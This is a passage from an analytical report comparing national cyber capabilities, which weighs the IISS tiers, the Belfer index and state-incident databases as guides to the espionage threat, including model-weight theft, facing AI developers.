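The IISS judged American offensive capability to be "probably more developed than that of any other country", but said its full potential "remains largely undemonstrated". The judgement therefore depends heavily on what analysts infer from American intelligence, industry and alliances. C4ISRNET's *Who can match the US as a cyber superpower?* (2021) reports the IISS view that American cyber intelligence is world-class, has global reach and benefits from partnerships with other capable states.

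In an interview that Strategic Study India (2020) republished, Greg Austin, who worked on the project at the IISS, explained why intelligence matters so much. An attacker who studies the computers at an Iranian centrifuge plant in 2006 and returns with attack code in 2009 may find that the software has changed. To keep the code usable, someone has to check the target almost daily. Austin thought the United States and its allies could sustain this work far better than any single country, including China. A thief would have to do the same work against a hardened AI developer that often changes its internal systems.

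The IISS assesses that China carries out large-scale cyber operations abroad to acquire intellectual property, gain political influence, spy on other states and prepare to cause disruption in a future conflict. According to the 2022 study, Chinese leaders treat the theft of state secrets and scientific information as urgent because China trails the leading European powers in some areas of science and industrial technology and is militarily weaker than the United States. Hacking also collects such secrets more efficiently than human spies do. The IISS found no comparable urgency about using cyber operations to influence foreign opinion.

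According to the 2021 assessment, as quoted by Breaking Defense, Russian campaigns showed "increasing levels of technical sophistication", but Russia did not seem to have prioritised the most precise tools, which are needed for high-intensity warfare. This criticism concerns effects operations. A service that lacks precise weapons for disabling an air-defence network could still be excellent at copying files.

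The IISS judged that Israel had a well-developed offensive capability and was ready to use it in many circumstances. It cited operations that others had attributed to Israel, including Stuxnet and a 2020 attack on an Iranian port.

The IISS rated Iran and North Korea much lower. Israel Hayom's *Israel ranks among strongest global cyber powers* (2021) quotes it as calling Iran a "determined cyber actor" against American, Gulf Arab and Israeli interests. Iran had used simple techniques widely and with some success, but it lacked the resources, talent and technical infrastructure for sophisticated operations. North Korea's techniques were also "relatively basic", and the IISS thought it incapable of sustained or sophisticated operations.

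The verdict on North Korea was the most contested. NK News reported that experts thought the IISS had underestimated the country's hackers by putting it level with Indonesia and Malaysia. Breaking Defense noted that In-Bum Chun, a retired South Korean general, had called North Korea a "cyber superpower". RSIS's *Mapping North Korean Cyber Strategies* (2022) argued that sanctions and the pandemic had pushed North Korean units to earn more money for the regime, and that this had made their methods more sophisticated and creative. The IISS itself said North Korea was the hardest of the 15 states to analyse, so its firm statement about what the country could not do is surprising.

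Austin called Iran and North Korea "bit-players" in the 2020 interview because they caused serious damage only every couple of years. He explicitly excluded espionage, so the remark is no reassurance to AI developers about either country.

### Why China and Russia are in tier two

A state needs world-leading strengths in every category to reach tier one. In 2021 the IISS found that China's core cyber defences were weak compared with American ones and that its policies for protecting critical infrastructure were at an early stage. Those weaknesses were enough to put China in tier two, however strong its offence was. National Technology's *UK ‘second tier’ cyberpower* reported that the IISS thought both China and Russia excelled at offence but were held back by relatively poor defences.

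The ranking also took industry into account. Austin compared the technology and telecommunications companies in the 2019 Fortune Global 500, a list of the world's largest firms. The United States had 14, mainland China had eight, and 26 of the other 28 were from close American allies. Russia's economy was only slightly larger than Australia's in 2020. The IISS set two non-offensive conditions for Russia to join the United States in tier one, substantially better cyber security and a bigger share of the global digital market, and said Russia would probably also have to develop better offensive military tools.

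This makes the tiers a poor list of threats. Weak defences in China do not directly protect a company that Chinese hackers are trying to enter. When the assessment came out, Marietje Schaake of Stanford's Cyber Policy Center argued in *China's cyber security a decade behind the US, despite hype* that China's weak security did not change its capacity or willingness to gain access to information by stealthy intrusion. A columnist in The Washington Times (2021) similarly warned against confusing cyber power with the ability to wage cyber warfare. Weak Chinese defences could help a victim indirectly if a friendly intelligence agency were inside the hackers' networks and saw an operation coming, but a developer can't count on being warned.

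The tiers group countries awkwardly for the same reason. Tier two contains China and Russia along with Canada, which the IISS thought still needed to improve its offensive cyber capability. Tier three contains Iran and North Korea along with Japan. A company that prepared only for countries in tiers one and two would prepare for Canada but not for North Korea.

China had another weakness in the intelligence category, and it too matters less for weight theft than for most spying. The IISS described China's analysis and dissemination of intelligence as "less mature", and four years later a report on The Republic of Agora (2025) still cited this as a possible flaw in the Chinese system. An agency that steals millions of personnel records needs good analysts to find the valuable ones and pass them to the right officials. Model weights don't need interpreting in this way, though the thief does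 need suitable computers and engineers to run the model.

### Judgement or scores

The IISS presents its approach as a broader, qualitative alternative to indices. Its researchers look at how a country's institutions, industry and alliances work together, which separate indicators can easily miss. In a note in the British chapter, the IISS warns that "all rudimentary scoring systems" have weaknesses. The note is about a ranking of AI research, which the chapter still cites. The chapter also cites Britain's first place in the ITU's Global Cybersecurity Index for 2018 as evidence of good security. The IISS considers such scores alongside other evidence and doesn't have to combine them by formula.

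The drawback is that outsiders cannot rerun the assessment, because its verdicts are in prose. The Belfer team, by contrast, could give every capability equal weight and see whether its ranking changed. OODA Loop's *Don’t Rely on Tiered Rankings to Measure Cyber Power* called the IISS assessment well researched, but noted that it relied mostly on public information and "intuitive analysis". Readers can still follow a chapter's argument and disagree with a step in it, as the critics of the North Korean verdict did.

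Nick Beecroft of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, objected to the comparison with China in *The West Should Not Be Complacent About China's Cyber Capabilities* (2021). He argued that having a capability matters less than getting results with it, and that results are hard to measure. Chinese hackers often collect data or secure access that may become useful only years later. China also prefers to keep its operations below the level of open confrontation and works hard to control information at home. An assessment at a single moment would therefore miss much of what China's strategy achieves.

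The IISS agrees that its assessments are snapshots, so the dispute is over how much can be learned from them. Beecroft is persuasive about the long-term contest between states, but also thought China's record already allowed a confident judgement of its ability and intent to steal information. That record included the theft of data on the F-35 fighter and the mass exploitation of Microsoft Exchange email servers in 2021. Beecroft was unsure what China gained from the theft. An AI developer mostly needs to know whether China can break into its systems, and Beecroft saw much less room for doubt about that.

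### The forecast of a ten-year American lead

News outlets reported the 2021 assessment largely as a forecast about China, but they disagreed on what it predicted. National Technology wrote that the American lead would last at least ten years. Fox News' *China's cyber power 'exaggerated,' at least decade behind US, new study says*, citing the Financial Times, said China was at least ten years from competing with the United States, largely because of its poor security. The Washington Times column said China might catch up within ten years, and Breaking Defense expected China to become a highly capable peer competitor over the next decade. In each version, the forecast was about cyber power as a whole.

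Austin had been more confident in 2020, when he expected the United States and its allies to pull further ahead of Russia, Iran and North Korea, with China "struggling somewhere in-between". He thought political reversals would slow China's technological progress.

The American lead in offensive cyber capabilities seems to have lasted less than five years. In April 2026 the Dutch military intelligence service, the MIVD, wrote that China "now probably stands on an equal footing" with the United States in this area, according to The Record's *China’s cyber capabilities now equal to the US, warns Dutch intelligence*. The MIVD also estimated that the Dutch authorities detect and deal with only a limited proportion of Chinese operations against Dutch interests. In its 2025 threat assessment, American intelligence called Chinese capabilities formidable but did not say they equalled those of the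 United States.

Nikita Shah of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) went further in CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* (May 2026), arguing that China outpaces the United States in some areas, including offensive capabilities. The best evidence is Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that penetrated American telecommunications networks so thoroughly that, two years later, the United States could not be confident of having removed it. Shah also describes a law that makes companies report newly found software flaws to the Chinese state, and private firms that hunt for such flaws on a large scale. The argument is weaker where it relies on "suggestions" that China built an AI system for finding vulnerabilities years before Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

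Both judgements rest on incomplete evidence, because Western analysts see the Chinese operations that target their own countries but few American operations against China. If American capability was largely undemonstrated in 2021, successful Chinese intrusions do not show which side is better. The MIVD may know more than it can publish, but the public evidence supports about as much certainty as its "probably" expresses.

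The forecast has held up better for defence. Shah notes that China has recently emphasised "technical resilience", which suggests that its leaders still see a need to strengthen their country's networks. But Ferren, Segal and Doshi argued in *The Cyber Gap* in September 2026 that the United States lacks the defences or the credible deterrent to counter Chinese hacking, and Shah says cuts since 2025 have crippled the main American cyber agencies. If they are right, the United States may no longer meet the IISS's rule for tier one, which requires world-leading strength in security as well as in offence.

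### Counting cyber forces

The IISS also publishes *The Military Balance*, an annual survey of the world's armed forces. For the 2022 edition it compared how the American, Chinese and Russian militaries divide their cyber forces between different roles. Pomerleau (2022), in *Russia and China devote more cyber forces to offensive operations than US*, gives these shares:

| Role | Russia | China | United States |
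|---|---|---|---|
| Effects | 33% | 18.2% | 2.8% |
| Incident response | 80% | 9.1% | 29% |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 50–54% | 50–54% | 50–54% |

"Effects" here covers actions to deny, degrade, disrupt or destroy, including some by proxies working with a government. It can also cover looking for vulnerabilities, writing malware and keeping control of compromised machines, all of which are also useful for espionage. The intelligence row covers work closer to stealing model weights, and the three countries are almost the same in that row.

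The IISS derived the shares from the roles it assigned to individual units, mostly of active-duty forces. Russia's shares add up to more than 160 per cent, so some units must count towards several roles. The figures may be shares of units rather than people, because China's 18.2 and 9.1 per cent match two elevenths and one eleventh, and Russia's 33 and 80 per cent match five fifteenths and twelve fifteenths. This could be a coincidence, but if it isn't, reclassifying one Chinese unit would move China's share by nine percentage points.

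A country that assigns a larger share of its cyber forces to effects does not necessarily assign more people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country has 50,000 people in its cyber forces and assigns 2.8 per cent of them to effects, while another has 4,000 and assigns 33 per cent. The first has 1,400 people in the role and the second has 1,320. The shares therefore support Pomerleau's headline, that Russia and China "devote more cyber forces" to offence than the United States, only as a claim about proportions.

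The count also leaves out many of the people a developer should worry about. *Military Cyber Capabilities*, the chapter that explains the method, focuses on cyber power owned by the military and states that a full assessment would have to include civilian and whole-of-government capacity. This omission is serious for Russia. The Carnegie Endowment has hypothesised that Russia's best offensive teams belong to agencies that specialise in intelligence and subversion. Russia's Information Operations Troops, the rough equivalent of a Western cyber command, were still at an early stage of development and seemed better suited to counterpropaganda.

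The same is true to varying degrees elsewhere. The IISS explained Britain's National Cyber Force to American readers by comparing it to a merger of the offensive cyber capabilities of Cyber Command, the NSA, the CIA and the FBI. At least the CIA and the FBI are civilian agencies. In China, the Ministry of State Security runs operations alongside the army, and private companies work for both. Thirteen countries attributed the Salt Typhoon campaign to three Chinese technology companies acting for the government, and a count of soldiers would not include those companies' employees.

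China has since reorganised the force that the IISS counted. On 19 April 2024 it abolished the Strategic Support Force, which had run the army's cyber operations since 2015, and created a separate Cyberspace Force, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Cyberspace Force* (2025). The MIVD thinks the change helped Chinese hackers adapt their tools and infrastructure more quickly in 2025.

Even an accurate, current headcount would be a weak guide to the quality of a country's best team. Smeets's list of components suggests that a large force may lack good exploits or people who understand the target. More staff do improve a country's chances of having one excellent team, and they allow it to run more operations at once and to duplicate work on purpose. The MIVD reported that several groups in one Chinese army unit competed in 2025 to find flaws in the same type of network device. The threat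 to the owners of such devices depended on how good the winning group was.

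## Ranking states by their recorded operations

Researchers can also rank states by how many publicly known cyber operations each has sponsored. Several groups keep databases of these operations, and anyone can count the entries. The Belfer index includes two such counts. They have an advantage over headcounts and strategy documents because almost every entry concerns an intrusion or attack that someone detected.

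### The four databases

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) maintains the *Cyber Operations Tracker*, which covers incidents since 2005 in which a state is the suspected sponsor. CFR compiles it from news stories, government statements, company reports and older lists, including the one kept by CSIS. Each entry describes either an incident or a hacking group. CFR's *Allanite* (2025), for example, is about a Russian group that spies on power utilities. The entries have fields for the type of operation, the sponsor, the victim and the victim government's response, but none for severity, so a count of entries gives reading one ministry's email the same weight as cutting off a city's power. The tracker had almost 200 entries and 16 suspected sponsors when CFR announced it in *Tracking State-Sponsored Cyber Operations*. The number of suspected sponsors has since risen to 34.

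CSIS's *Significant Cyber Incidents* is a looser prose timeline that goes back to 2006. CSIS staff don't score the entries for severity or record sponsors in a separate field. In May 2025, *Significant Cyber Incidents Since 2006* (2025) had a stated focus on state actions, espionage and attacks that cost more than a million dollars. The current wording is mostly about the type of victim, and the list has become very mixed. Only two of the 13 entries for September 2026 contain an accusation against a state. The state is China in both, and one is about academic collaborations, not hacking. Three other entries concern AI agents, with no government accused.

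The Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset (DCID) is narrower and more systematic. It covers only operations between pairs of rival states, or dyads. In Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, Ryan Maness, Brandon Valeriano and three colleagues describe version 2.0, which contains 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020. Each entry needs a news article and, starting with version 2.0, a technical report. The team leaders check every entry. An operation counts as one incident, however many separate attacks it involved. Espionage makes up 61 per cent of the incidents.

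The DCID team scores severity from 1, for probing a network, to 10, for an operation that directly causes mass deaths. None of the 433 incidents scores above 6, although the period includes Stuxnet and the Ukrainian power cuts. Because the dataset covers only rival states, it would exclude espionage between allies, such as GCHQ's operation against Belgium's Belgacom or a friendly state's theft of an American company's model weights.

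The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) is the most current of the four. The University of Heidelberg leads it, with partners in Austria, Germany and Estonia. Software collects reports every day, and specialists in IT forensics, political science and international law code each incident against 60 criteria. According to EuRepoC's *Methodology*, to be included an incident must have compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and someone must have reported it publicly. It must also have a political dimension, such as a government victim, a state attacker or a public political dispute. Since February 2023 the team has also included any incident against critical infrastructure. An unattributed theft from a commercial AI developer might not qualify unless politicians took it up.

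EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* contains 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. EuRepoC's severity score, which it calls intensity, combines how long an incident and its effects lasted with how critical the targets were. More recent figures come from its quarterly *Cyber Conflict Briefing*, including the issues by Zettl-Schabath, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 and by Zettl-Schabath, Rottinger and colleagues (2026) for the second quarter of 2026.

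| Database | Period | Operations by suspected sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| CFR tracker | Since 2005 (total undated) | China, Russia, Iran and North Korea together 77% |
| CSIS list | April to September 2026 | China 4, Iran 4, Russia 1, North Korea 1 |
| DCID 2.0 | 2000 to 2020 | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and the United States most active |
| EuRepoC | October to December 2025 | China almost a quarter of 207, Russia 21 |
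| EuRepoC | April to June 2026 | Iran 13 of 162, ahead of China, North Korea and Russia |

The CSIS figures come from a hand count of 37 entries, and another reader could easily count differently. Two of the Chinese cases are tentative, and two of the Iranian ones may belong to a single campaign against American water systems. The count leaves out two entries linked to a country only by the location of some servers.

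The same four countries lead every list, joined by the United States in one, but their order is much less stable. Iran came first in EuRepoC's figures for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel. More than half of the incidents that EuRepoC traced to the Iranian government came from Handala, a group that often publicises its own attacks on Telegram. Iran's hackers had a reason to attack and wanted publicity, which explains the jump better than a sudden gain in skill.

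China's total depends heavily on how EuRepoC counts operations. China's share of the 207 operations in one quarterly briefing, almost 25%, would be about 50 operations, but *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) counts only 34 operations attributed to China in all of 2025. One likely reason is that the quarterly briefings count operations when the team adds them to the database, even if they began years earlier.

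### How an operation becomes an entry

An operation is recorded only if someone detects it, attributes it to a state and publishes the attribution. A coder then has to find the report and decide that it fits the database's rules. Operations drop out at every stage, at different rates for different states.

Rankings based on recorded operations leave out many espionage operations, because the victims never notice them or can't tell who was responsible. In the last quarter of 2025, EuRepoC recorded 16 espionage operations by Chinese actors and four by Russian ones. It recorded another 39 cases of pure espionage that nobody had attributed, which could reverse the order of almost any two states if they were attributed.

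Investigators also get attributions wrong at first, sometimes because the attackers deliberately mislead them. When hackers attacked the French broadcaster TV5 Monde in 2015, early reports attributed the attack to a terrorist-affiliated group called the Cyber Caliphate, and French suspicion of Russian intelligence emerged only months later. More recently, analysts have suggested that some Chinese state hackers use ransomware to disguise their operations, which would cause those operations to be counted as criminal.

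A new judgement about who is behind one group can reassign a whole series of attacks to a state. In 2022 and 2023, outsiders mostly regarded NoName057(16), a group that floods websites with traffic, as pro-Russian volunteers. In December 2025 the United States and its partners concluded that an organisation created on behalf of the Kremlin had set the group up. It was the most active group in EuRepoC's European data for 2025, although the same governments judged its attacks less complex than those of professional state hackers. Counting its attacks as Russian state operations would make Russia look more active but would provide no information about its best teams.

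Publishing information about a cyber operation is partly a political choice. Intelligence agencies and security companies hold back some of what they know to protect national security or trade secrets. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, in which the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung compares 164 official attributions, treats them as a policy instrument that governments use to deter attackers and raise awareness of threats. According to EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, most attributions come within four months of the start of an incident, but some take 50 months or longer. Germany, for example, did not officially blame Russian military intelligence for an August 2024 attack on its air traffic control agency until December 2025. Because of these delays, counts of recent operations are incomplete.

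The counts also depend on EuRepoC's rules for including and coding operations. Rottinger and colleagues explain that China's count is comparatively low partly because reports often describe a broad campaign, such as the mass exploitation of a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint servers, without listing the victims. EuRepoC can then record only one operation, however many organisations the hackers entered. Bund, Rottinger and Zettl-Schabath (2025), in *Cyber Conflict Briefing*, attribute part of the higher level of recorded activity since February 2023 to EuRepoC's wider criteria for inclusion.

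The combined effect is easier to see with numbers. Call the share of a state's operations that end up in a database its exposure:

recorded entries = operations × exposure

The figures below are invented.

| Stage | Careful state | Careless state |
|---|---|---|
| Operations carried out | 100 | 30 |
| Operations detected | 10 | 24 |
| Operations attributed to the state | 5 | 18 |
| Operations published and coded | 2 | 12 |
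| Exposure | 2% | 40% |

A ranking by entries puts the careless state far ahead, by 12 entries to 2, although the careful state carried out more than three times as many operations. Dividing each count by that state's exposure would recover the true totals, but nobody outside the careful state knows that its exposure is 2 per cent. An analyst who guessed 1 per cent would estimate that it carried out 200 operations, while a guess of 4 per cent would give 50.

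Luck also affects the careful state's count more. If each of its 100 operations independently had a 2 per cent chance of exposure, the state would have about a 13 per cent chance (0.98^100) of having no entries. The two operations that were exposed would probably be among its clumsiest, so analysts would underestimate its skill as well as its activity. Real differences in exposure may be smaller than in this example, but nobody can measure them from the databases alone.

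### Who reports, and on whom

Much of the material in the databases comes from companies that sell security. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A tale of two cybers*, studied how that affects the record. They collected 700 threat reports published over about a decade from 2009, 629 from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centres. Only 82 of the commercial reports (13 per cent) discussed threats to civil society, and only 22 made them the main subject (iGuRu.gr, 2020). In three case studies, they also followed how firms and research centres reported on operations against civil society.

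They attribute this to selection by the firms, which investigate only some threats, mainly expensive attacks on prominent victims, and then publish on only some of those. Organisations that can't afford high-end protection tend to be left out. In their view, commercial reporting "functions as much as advertising as intelligence".

The 13 per cent figure doesn't prove neglect by itself, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society. But it is plausible that commercial firms under-report these attacks. If they do, a state whose hackers mainly pursue dissidents and journalists will look less active than one whose hackers target banks and defence contractors. AI developers are more like banks and defence contractors, so commercial firms probably cover attacks on them better than attacks on activists, though a firm may still keep quiet if its client asks.

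Language and geography also affect these records. CFR says most entries in its tracker name victims in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and India because the tracker over-reports incidents in countries where English is widely spoken or where security companies publish in English. In EuRepoC's data, actors in the United States make more attributions than those in any other country, and most attributions point to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Within the European Union, actors in Slovakia make the most attributions because one large security company has its headquarters there.

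This helps explain why the record contains so few American and allied operations. A Western security company has little to gain from exposing its own government or that government's allies, which may also be its customers. Western firms also organise their work around the usual adversaries. Recorded Future's *Cyber on the Geopolitical Battlefield* calls China, Russia, Iran and North Korea the "Big Four" and groups all other countries together, though the company identified at least 20 groups in 13 of those other countries in 2025.

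In EuRepoC's briefing for the second quarter of 2026, the chart of suspected countries of origin includes Belarus, the Philippines and Vietnam but not the United States or Israel, which were both in conflict with Iran at the time. It is hard to believe that those two countries carried out no cyber operations. The CSIS list for June 2026 records cyberattacks that disrupted card services at three Iranian banks, but Iran had not publicly attributed them. If a Western government was responsible, the list includes its operation without linking it to that government.

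The DCID team tried harder than most to find American operations, and says that version 2.0 contains more of them than other collections do. The team used the same kinds of public sources for the United States as for other countries. It also acknowledges a bias it cannot remove, because people from numerous American government agencies contributed to the project.

Chinese and Russian attributions can fill some of the gap, because investigators in those countries can see victims that Western companies can't and have no reason to protect the US government. In 2015 Kaspersky, a Russian security company, exposed the Equation Group, a highly skilled team that outside researchers have linked to the NSA. CFR drew on Kaspersky's records when it built its tracker. In 2022 Chinese authorities accused the NSA of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an.

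The sources of these reports have their own reasons to exaggerate, and the reports vary greatly in quality. In June 2026 Russia's Federal Security Service said that foreign intelligence agencies had infected senior officials' phones with malware. It offered no technical evidence and named no country, so a coder could not assign the operation to anyone. Such reports are also scarce. EuRepoC finds that only a small proportion of attributions come from autocratic or hybrid regimes, and that many of those from autocracies are hackers claiming their own attacks. Adding these reports improves the record, but American exposure remains far below China's.

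### The case for using the records

Maness, Valeriano and their colleagues argue that this kind of data can be useful despite secrecy, because covert operations can still leave evidence that researchers can identify and code, and without data commentators resort to guessing. Schulze (2022), in *Quantifying Cyber Conflict*, makes a similar case for EuRepoC, which he helped to set up. He also points out that most earlier collections do not deal with uncertainty about attribution, and that many do not clearly state their rules for including and coding incidents. EuRepoC's coders revisit old incidents when new information appears, which should correct some early mistakes.

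These databases are better evidence of what a state can do than of what it can't. If investigators have good grounds for attributing a difficult intrusion to a state, then that state had people who could do it, whatever its official strategy or announcements say. The record therefore sets a minimum for a state's ability, and its actual ability may be greater. A company should take well-attributed espionage by Chinese groups seriously, but it should not be reassured because few operations by Israel or France are recorded.

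Raw counts also give trivial attacks too much weight, and severity scores help correct this. NoName057(16) might flood ten websites with traffic for an afternoon while another group spends two years inside a ministry's network, and a raw count would record ten operations for the first and one for the second. EuRepoC's score can also register serious theft, since it reflects the sensitivity of stolen data as well as disruption.

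But weighting by severity only affects recorded operations. Suppose the careless state's 12 operations each score 2 on the DCID scale, for a total of 24. The careful state's two operations would total only 20 even if both scored 10, the level for mass deaths. Ranking by average severity would remove the advantage of having more recorded operations, but the careful state's position would then depend on two cases that were discovered by accident.

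The scores also measure harm rather than skill, so an unsophisticated attack on a hospital can score higher than a skilful theft with no visible effects. EuRepoC does collect some evidence that bears more directly on skill, including whether the attackers used a zero-day. They did so in 3 per cent of the incidents it added in the second quarter of 2026 (only about five of 162), up from 1.6 per cent in the first. Some of the quarter's zero-day attacks came from a group that Google links to China, but Zettl-Schabath and colleagues also describe one by ShinyHunters, a criminal gang that hit more than 100 organisations through a flaw in Oracle's PeopleSoft software.

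## Where the rankings agree and disagree

The 2022 Belfer index covers all 15 states that the IISS assessed in 2021 except Indonesia. The table gives each state's IISS tier and three Belfer ranks out of 30: overall, capability for destruction ("Offense" in the Belfer Center's chart) and capability for foreign intelligence.

| State | IISS tier | Overall | Destruction capability | Intelligence capability |
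|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Russia | 2 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Australia | 2 | 5 | 26 | 11 |
| France | 2 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 13 | 18 | 14 |
| Israel | 2 | 19 | 23 | 5 |
| Vietnam | 3 | 8 | 7 | 20 |
| Iran | 3 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| North Korea | 3 | 14 | 8 | 29 |
| Japan | 3 | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| India | 3 | 26 | 24 | 28 |
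| Malaysia | 3 | 28 | 15 | 12 |

Vietnam's rank comes from Belfer's printed top ten. Belfer's chart swaps Vietnam with South Korea, but this does not affect the comparison because the IISS did not assess South Korea.

### Counting pairs

The IISS doesn't order states within a tier, so the fairest comparison pairs each tier-two state with each tier-three state. The two sources agree about a pair if Belfer also ranks the tier-two state higher. With seven states in tier two and six in tier three, there are 42 pairs. This count leaves out the United States, which is first in every ranking and would add 13 easy agreements.

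Belfer's overall ranking agrees with the IISS on 35 of the 42 pairs. Four of the seven disagreements involve Israel, which Belfer ranks below Vietnam, Iran, North Korea and Japan. In the other three, Belfer ranks Canada below Vietnam and Iran, and France below Vietnam. If the tiers were unrelated to Belfer's order, we would expect about 21 agreements. Only 44 of the 1,716 ways to pick seven of the 13 states for tier two would produce 35 or more, so the match is unlikely to be luck.

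The order for destruction capability agrees on only 18 pairs, slightly fewer than expected by chance. China and Russia account for 12 of these because they each outrank all six tier-three states. France outranks India, Japan and Malaysia. Canada, Israel and the United Kingdom each outrank only India, and Australia outranks none of the six.

The low count does not prove that either source is wrong about offence. The IISS bases its tiers on cyber power as a whole, including defence, industry and diplomacy, so a state in tier three can still be good at offensive operations. The IISS has never published a ranking of offence alone.

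The same count for other Belfer orders gives a more surprising result:

| Belfer order | Pairs that agree with the IISS (of 42) |
|---|---|
| Overall | 35 |
| Destruction, capability only | 18 |
| Destruction, capability × intent | 28 |
| Foreign intelligence, capability only | 37 |
| Foreign intelligence, capability × intent | 42 |

When Belfer's foreign intelligence scores for capability and intent are multiplied, every tier-two state outranks every tier-three state, with the lowest tier-two state, Russia, in tenth place and the highest tier-three state, Vietnam, in 14th. This agreement is less informative than it looks for an AI developer worried about espionage, because it depends partly on Belfer's intent questions, which reward governments for acknowledging that they spy. Japan, a tier-three state, has the seventh-highest capability and would outrank four tier-two states, including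 Russia, if it did not rank 22nd for intent. Two sources could also agree without either having measured intelligence ability, if both rate rich countries with famous intelligence agencies highly.

### Israel

Israel's 23rd place for destruction capability is the hardest result in the table to believe, because the IISS judged its offensive capability to be well developed. Belfer charts scores by objective but not by indicator, so outsiders have to infer which indicators pulled Israel down. The most likely cause is the counts of attributed attacks, which leave out operations that a country successfully keeps deniable. In *Offensive Cyber Operations As a Tool of War* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2024), Lior Tabansky of Tel Aviv University lists operations that stopped work at an Iranian port in 2020, paralysed Iran's railways and disrupted its fuel supply in 2021, and halted production at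 three steel companies in 2022. He presents them as Israeli and names deniability and range as the two advantages that cyber weapons give Israel.

Counts of attributed attacks could miss a large share of Israel's operations. *Unit 8200* (2019), a study of Israel's main signals intelligence unit, connects the unit with four widely known operations, including Stuxnet, and lists five more campaigns that are suspected but unattributed. The operations that are counted add little to Israel's score. Stuxnet counts as one attack, though Tabansky credits it with disabling at least 1,000 of the 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Belfer's indicator for the age of a national cyber command may also lower Israel's score, because so much of the country's skill is in an intelligence unit.

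Israel's intelligence capability, by contrast, ranks fifth. Private surveillance companies count towards that score, and Israel has many of them, so this proxy probably raises its rank.

Neither result explains why Israel is only 19th overall. It ranks sixth for foreign intelligence, and its fourth place for intent lifts it to ninth for destruction when intent is multiplied by capability. Its overall rank is low because it places between 23rd and 29th for intent on five other objectives: surveillance, defence, information control, commerce and norms. Its 25th place for intent to defend its own networks is especially odd, because it ranks seventh for the capability to do so, and Jerusalem Strategic Tribune reports that the IISS rates its civilian cybersecurity as particularly strong. Belfer's researchers answered the intent questions largely by searching government websites, so the low rank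 may mean only that they found few suitable documents.

Schneier noted that Israel was 11th in the 2020 index. Moving Israel back to 11th and keeping the other states in the same order would raise the number of pairs on which the rankings agree from 35 to 37.

### North Korea

The IISS and Belfer differ less on North Korea than its ranks suggest. According to RSIS, the IISS saw strengths in offensive operations and significant weaknesses in sophisticated cyber intelligence. Belfer's capability ranks follow the same pattern, with North Korea eighth for destruction and 29th for foreign intelligence.

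The sources differ in how they combine the categories. An index that adds up scores is compensatory, meaning that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Belfer ranks North Korea last of 30 for capability in surveillance, information control and commerce, but first for amassing wealth and, after the multiplication, sixth for destruction. Those two results lift it to 14th overall. The IISS assigns tiers without adding up scores. It reserves tier two for states with world-leading strengths in some categories, and it evidently did not consider North Korea's offensive operations world-leading.

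The wealth objective, on which only four states scored, accounts for much of this. North Korea gained the most from it, so removing it would either lower North Korea's rank or leave it unchanged.

That score is based on real evidence. Sharma (2024), in *North Korea's Cyber Strategy*, cites a United Nations panel's finding that the country stole $3 billion in virtual assets through 58 attacks on cryptocurrency platforms between 2017 and 2023, or about $50 million an attack. But Belfer had to estimate much of its other data on North Korea. Of the 29 indicators, the team lists ten for which it estimated some values, and North Korea is the only state that needed an estimate for all ten.

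The IISS verdict is also questionable. According to NK News, it held that a shortage of skilled hackers limited North Korea's operations. Fifty-eight thefts in seven years are hard to reconcile with the view that the country could not sustain operations, although cryptocurrency platforms may have been easy targets. *North Korea's Evolving Cyber Strategies* describes a rival school of thought, which holds that strategic necessity has gradually made the country's capabilities broader and more sophisticated. Some evidence from espionage also supports this view. RSIS reports that in January 2021 North Korea set up a unit called Bureau 325 to obtain research on COVID-19 vaccines, staffed with elite hackers and graduates in computer science and biochemistry. A month later, South Korean intelligence said that North Korean hackers had tried to break into the drug company Pfizer. North Korea's 29th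 place for intelligence capability is therefore weak evidence that it poses little threat to AI developers.

### Iran, Vietnam and the Western allies

Iran and Vietnam both rank in the top seven for destruction capability and much lower for foreign intelligence. Iran probably ranks high for destruction because many attacks have been attributed to it. The IISS gave more weight to Iran's domestic conditions, and thought economic and political hardship would stop it improving its defences "easily or quickly" (quoted in Israel Hayom). OODA Loop was surprised that the IISS put Iran in tier three.

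Vietnam ranks last for defence capability and 29th for commerce, but third for intent across all objectives, and it was one of the four states that scored on wealth. Its seventh place for destruction capability may partly reflect its high-tech exports, since foreign companies assemble a lot of electronics there. However, according to TelecomTV's *New report says China and Russia are not the cyber superpowers*, the IISS found that Vietnam had shown effective offensive capabilities but had few allies. Exports may also help to explain why Malaysia ranks above the United Kingdom for destruction capability.

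The IISS and Belfer disagree directly about Britain's offensive capability, and the tiers don't explain the difference. The IISS broadly accepted Britain's claim to be a world leader in offensive cyber, while Belfer ranks Britain 16th and Australia 26th for destruction capability. Attack counts probably explain much of this, since they miss many allied operations. Australia, Canada, Israel and the United Kingdom are involved in 21 of the 24 disagreements about destruction capability, which looks more like a bias in the evidence than four separate mistakes.

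### What agreement at the top is worth

Both sources put the United States first and place China, Russia and the United Kingdom high. This agreement is not strong confirmation, because their evidence overlaps. Both rely on published strategies, official admissions and public reports of attacks, and most of those reports come from Western governments and companies. Both assessments therefore omit any state that is missing from the public record.

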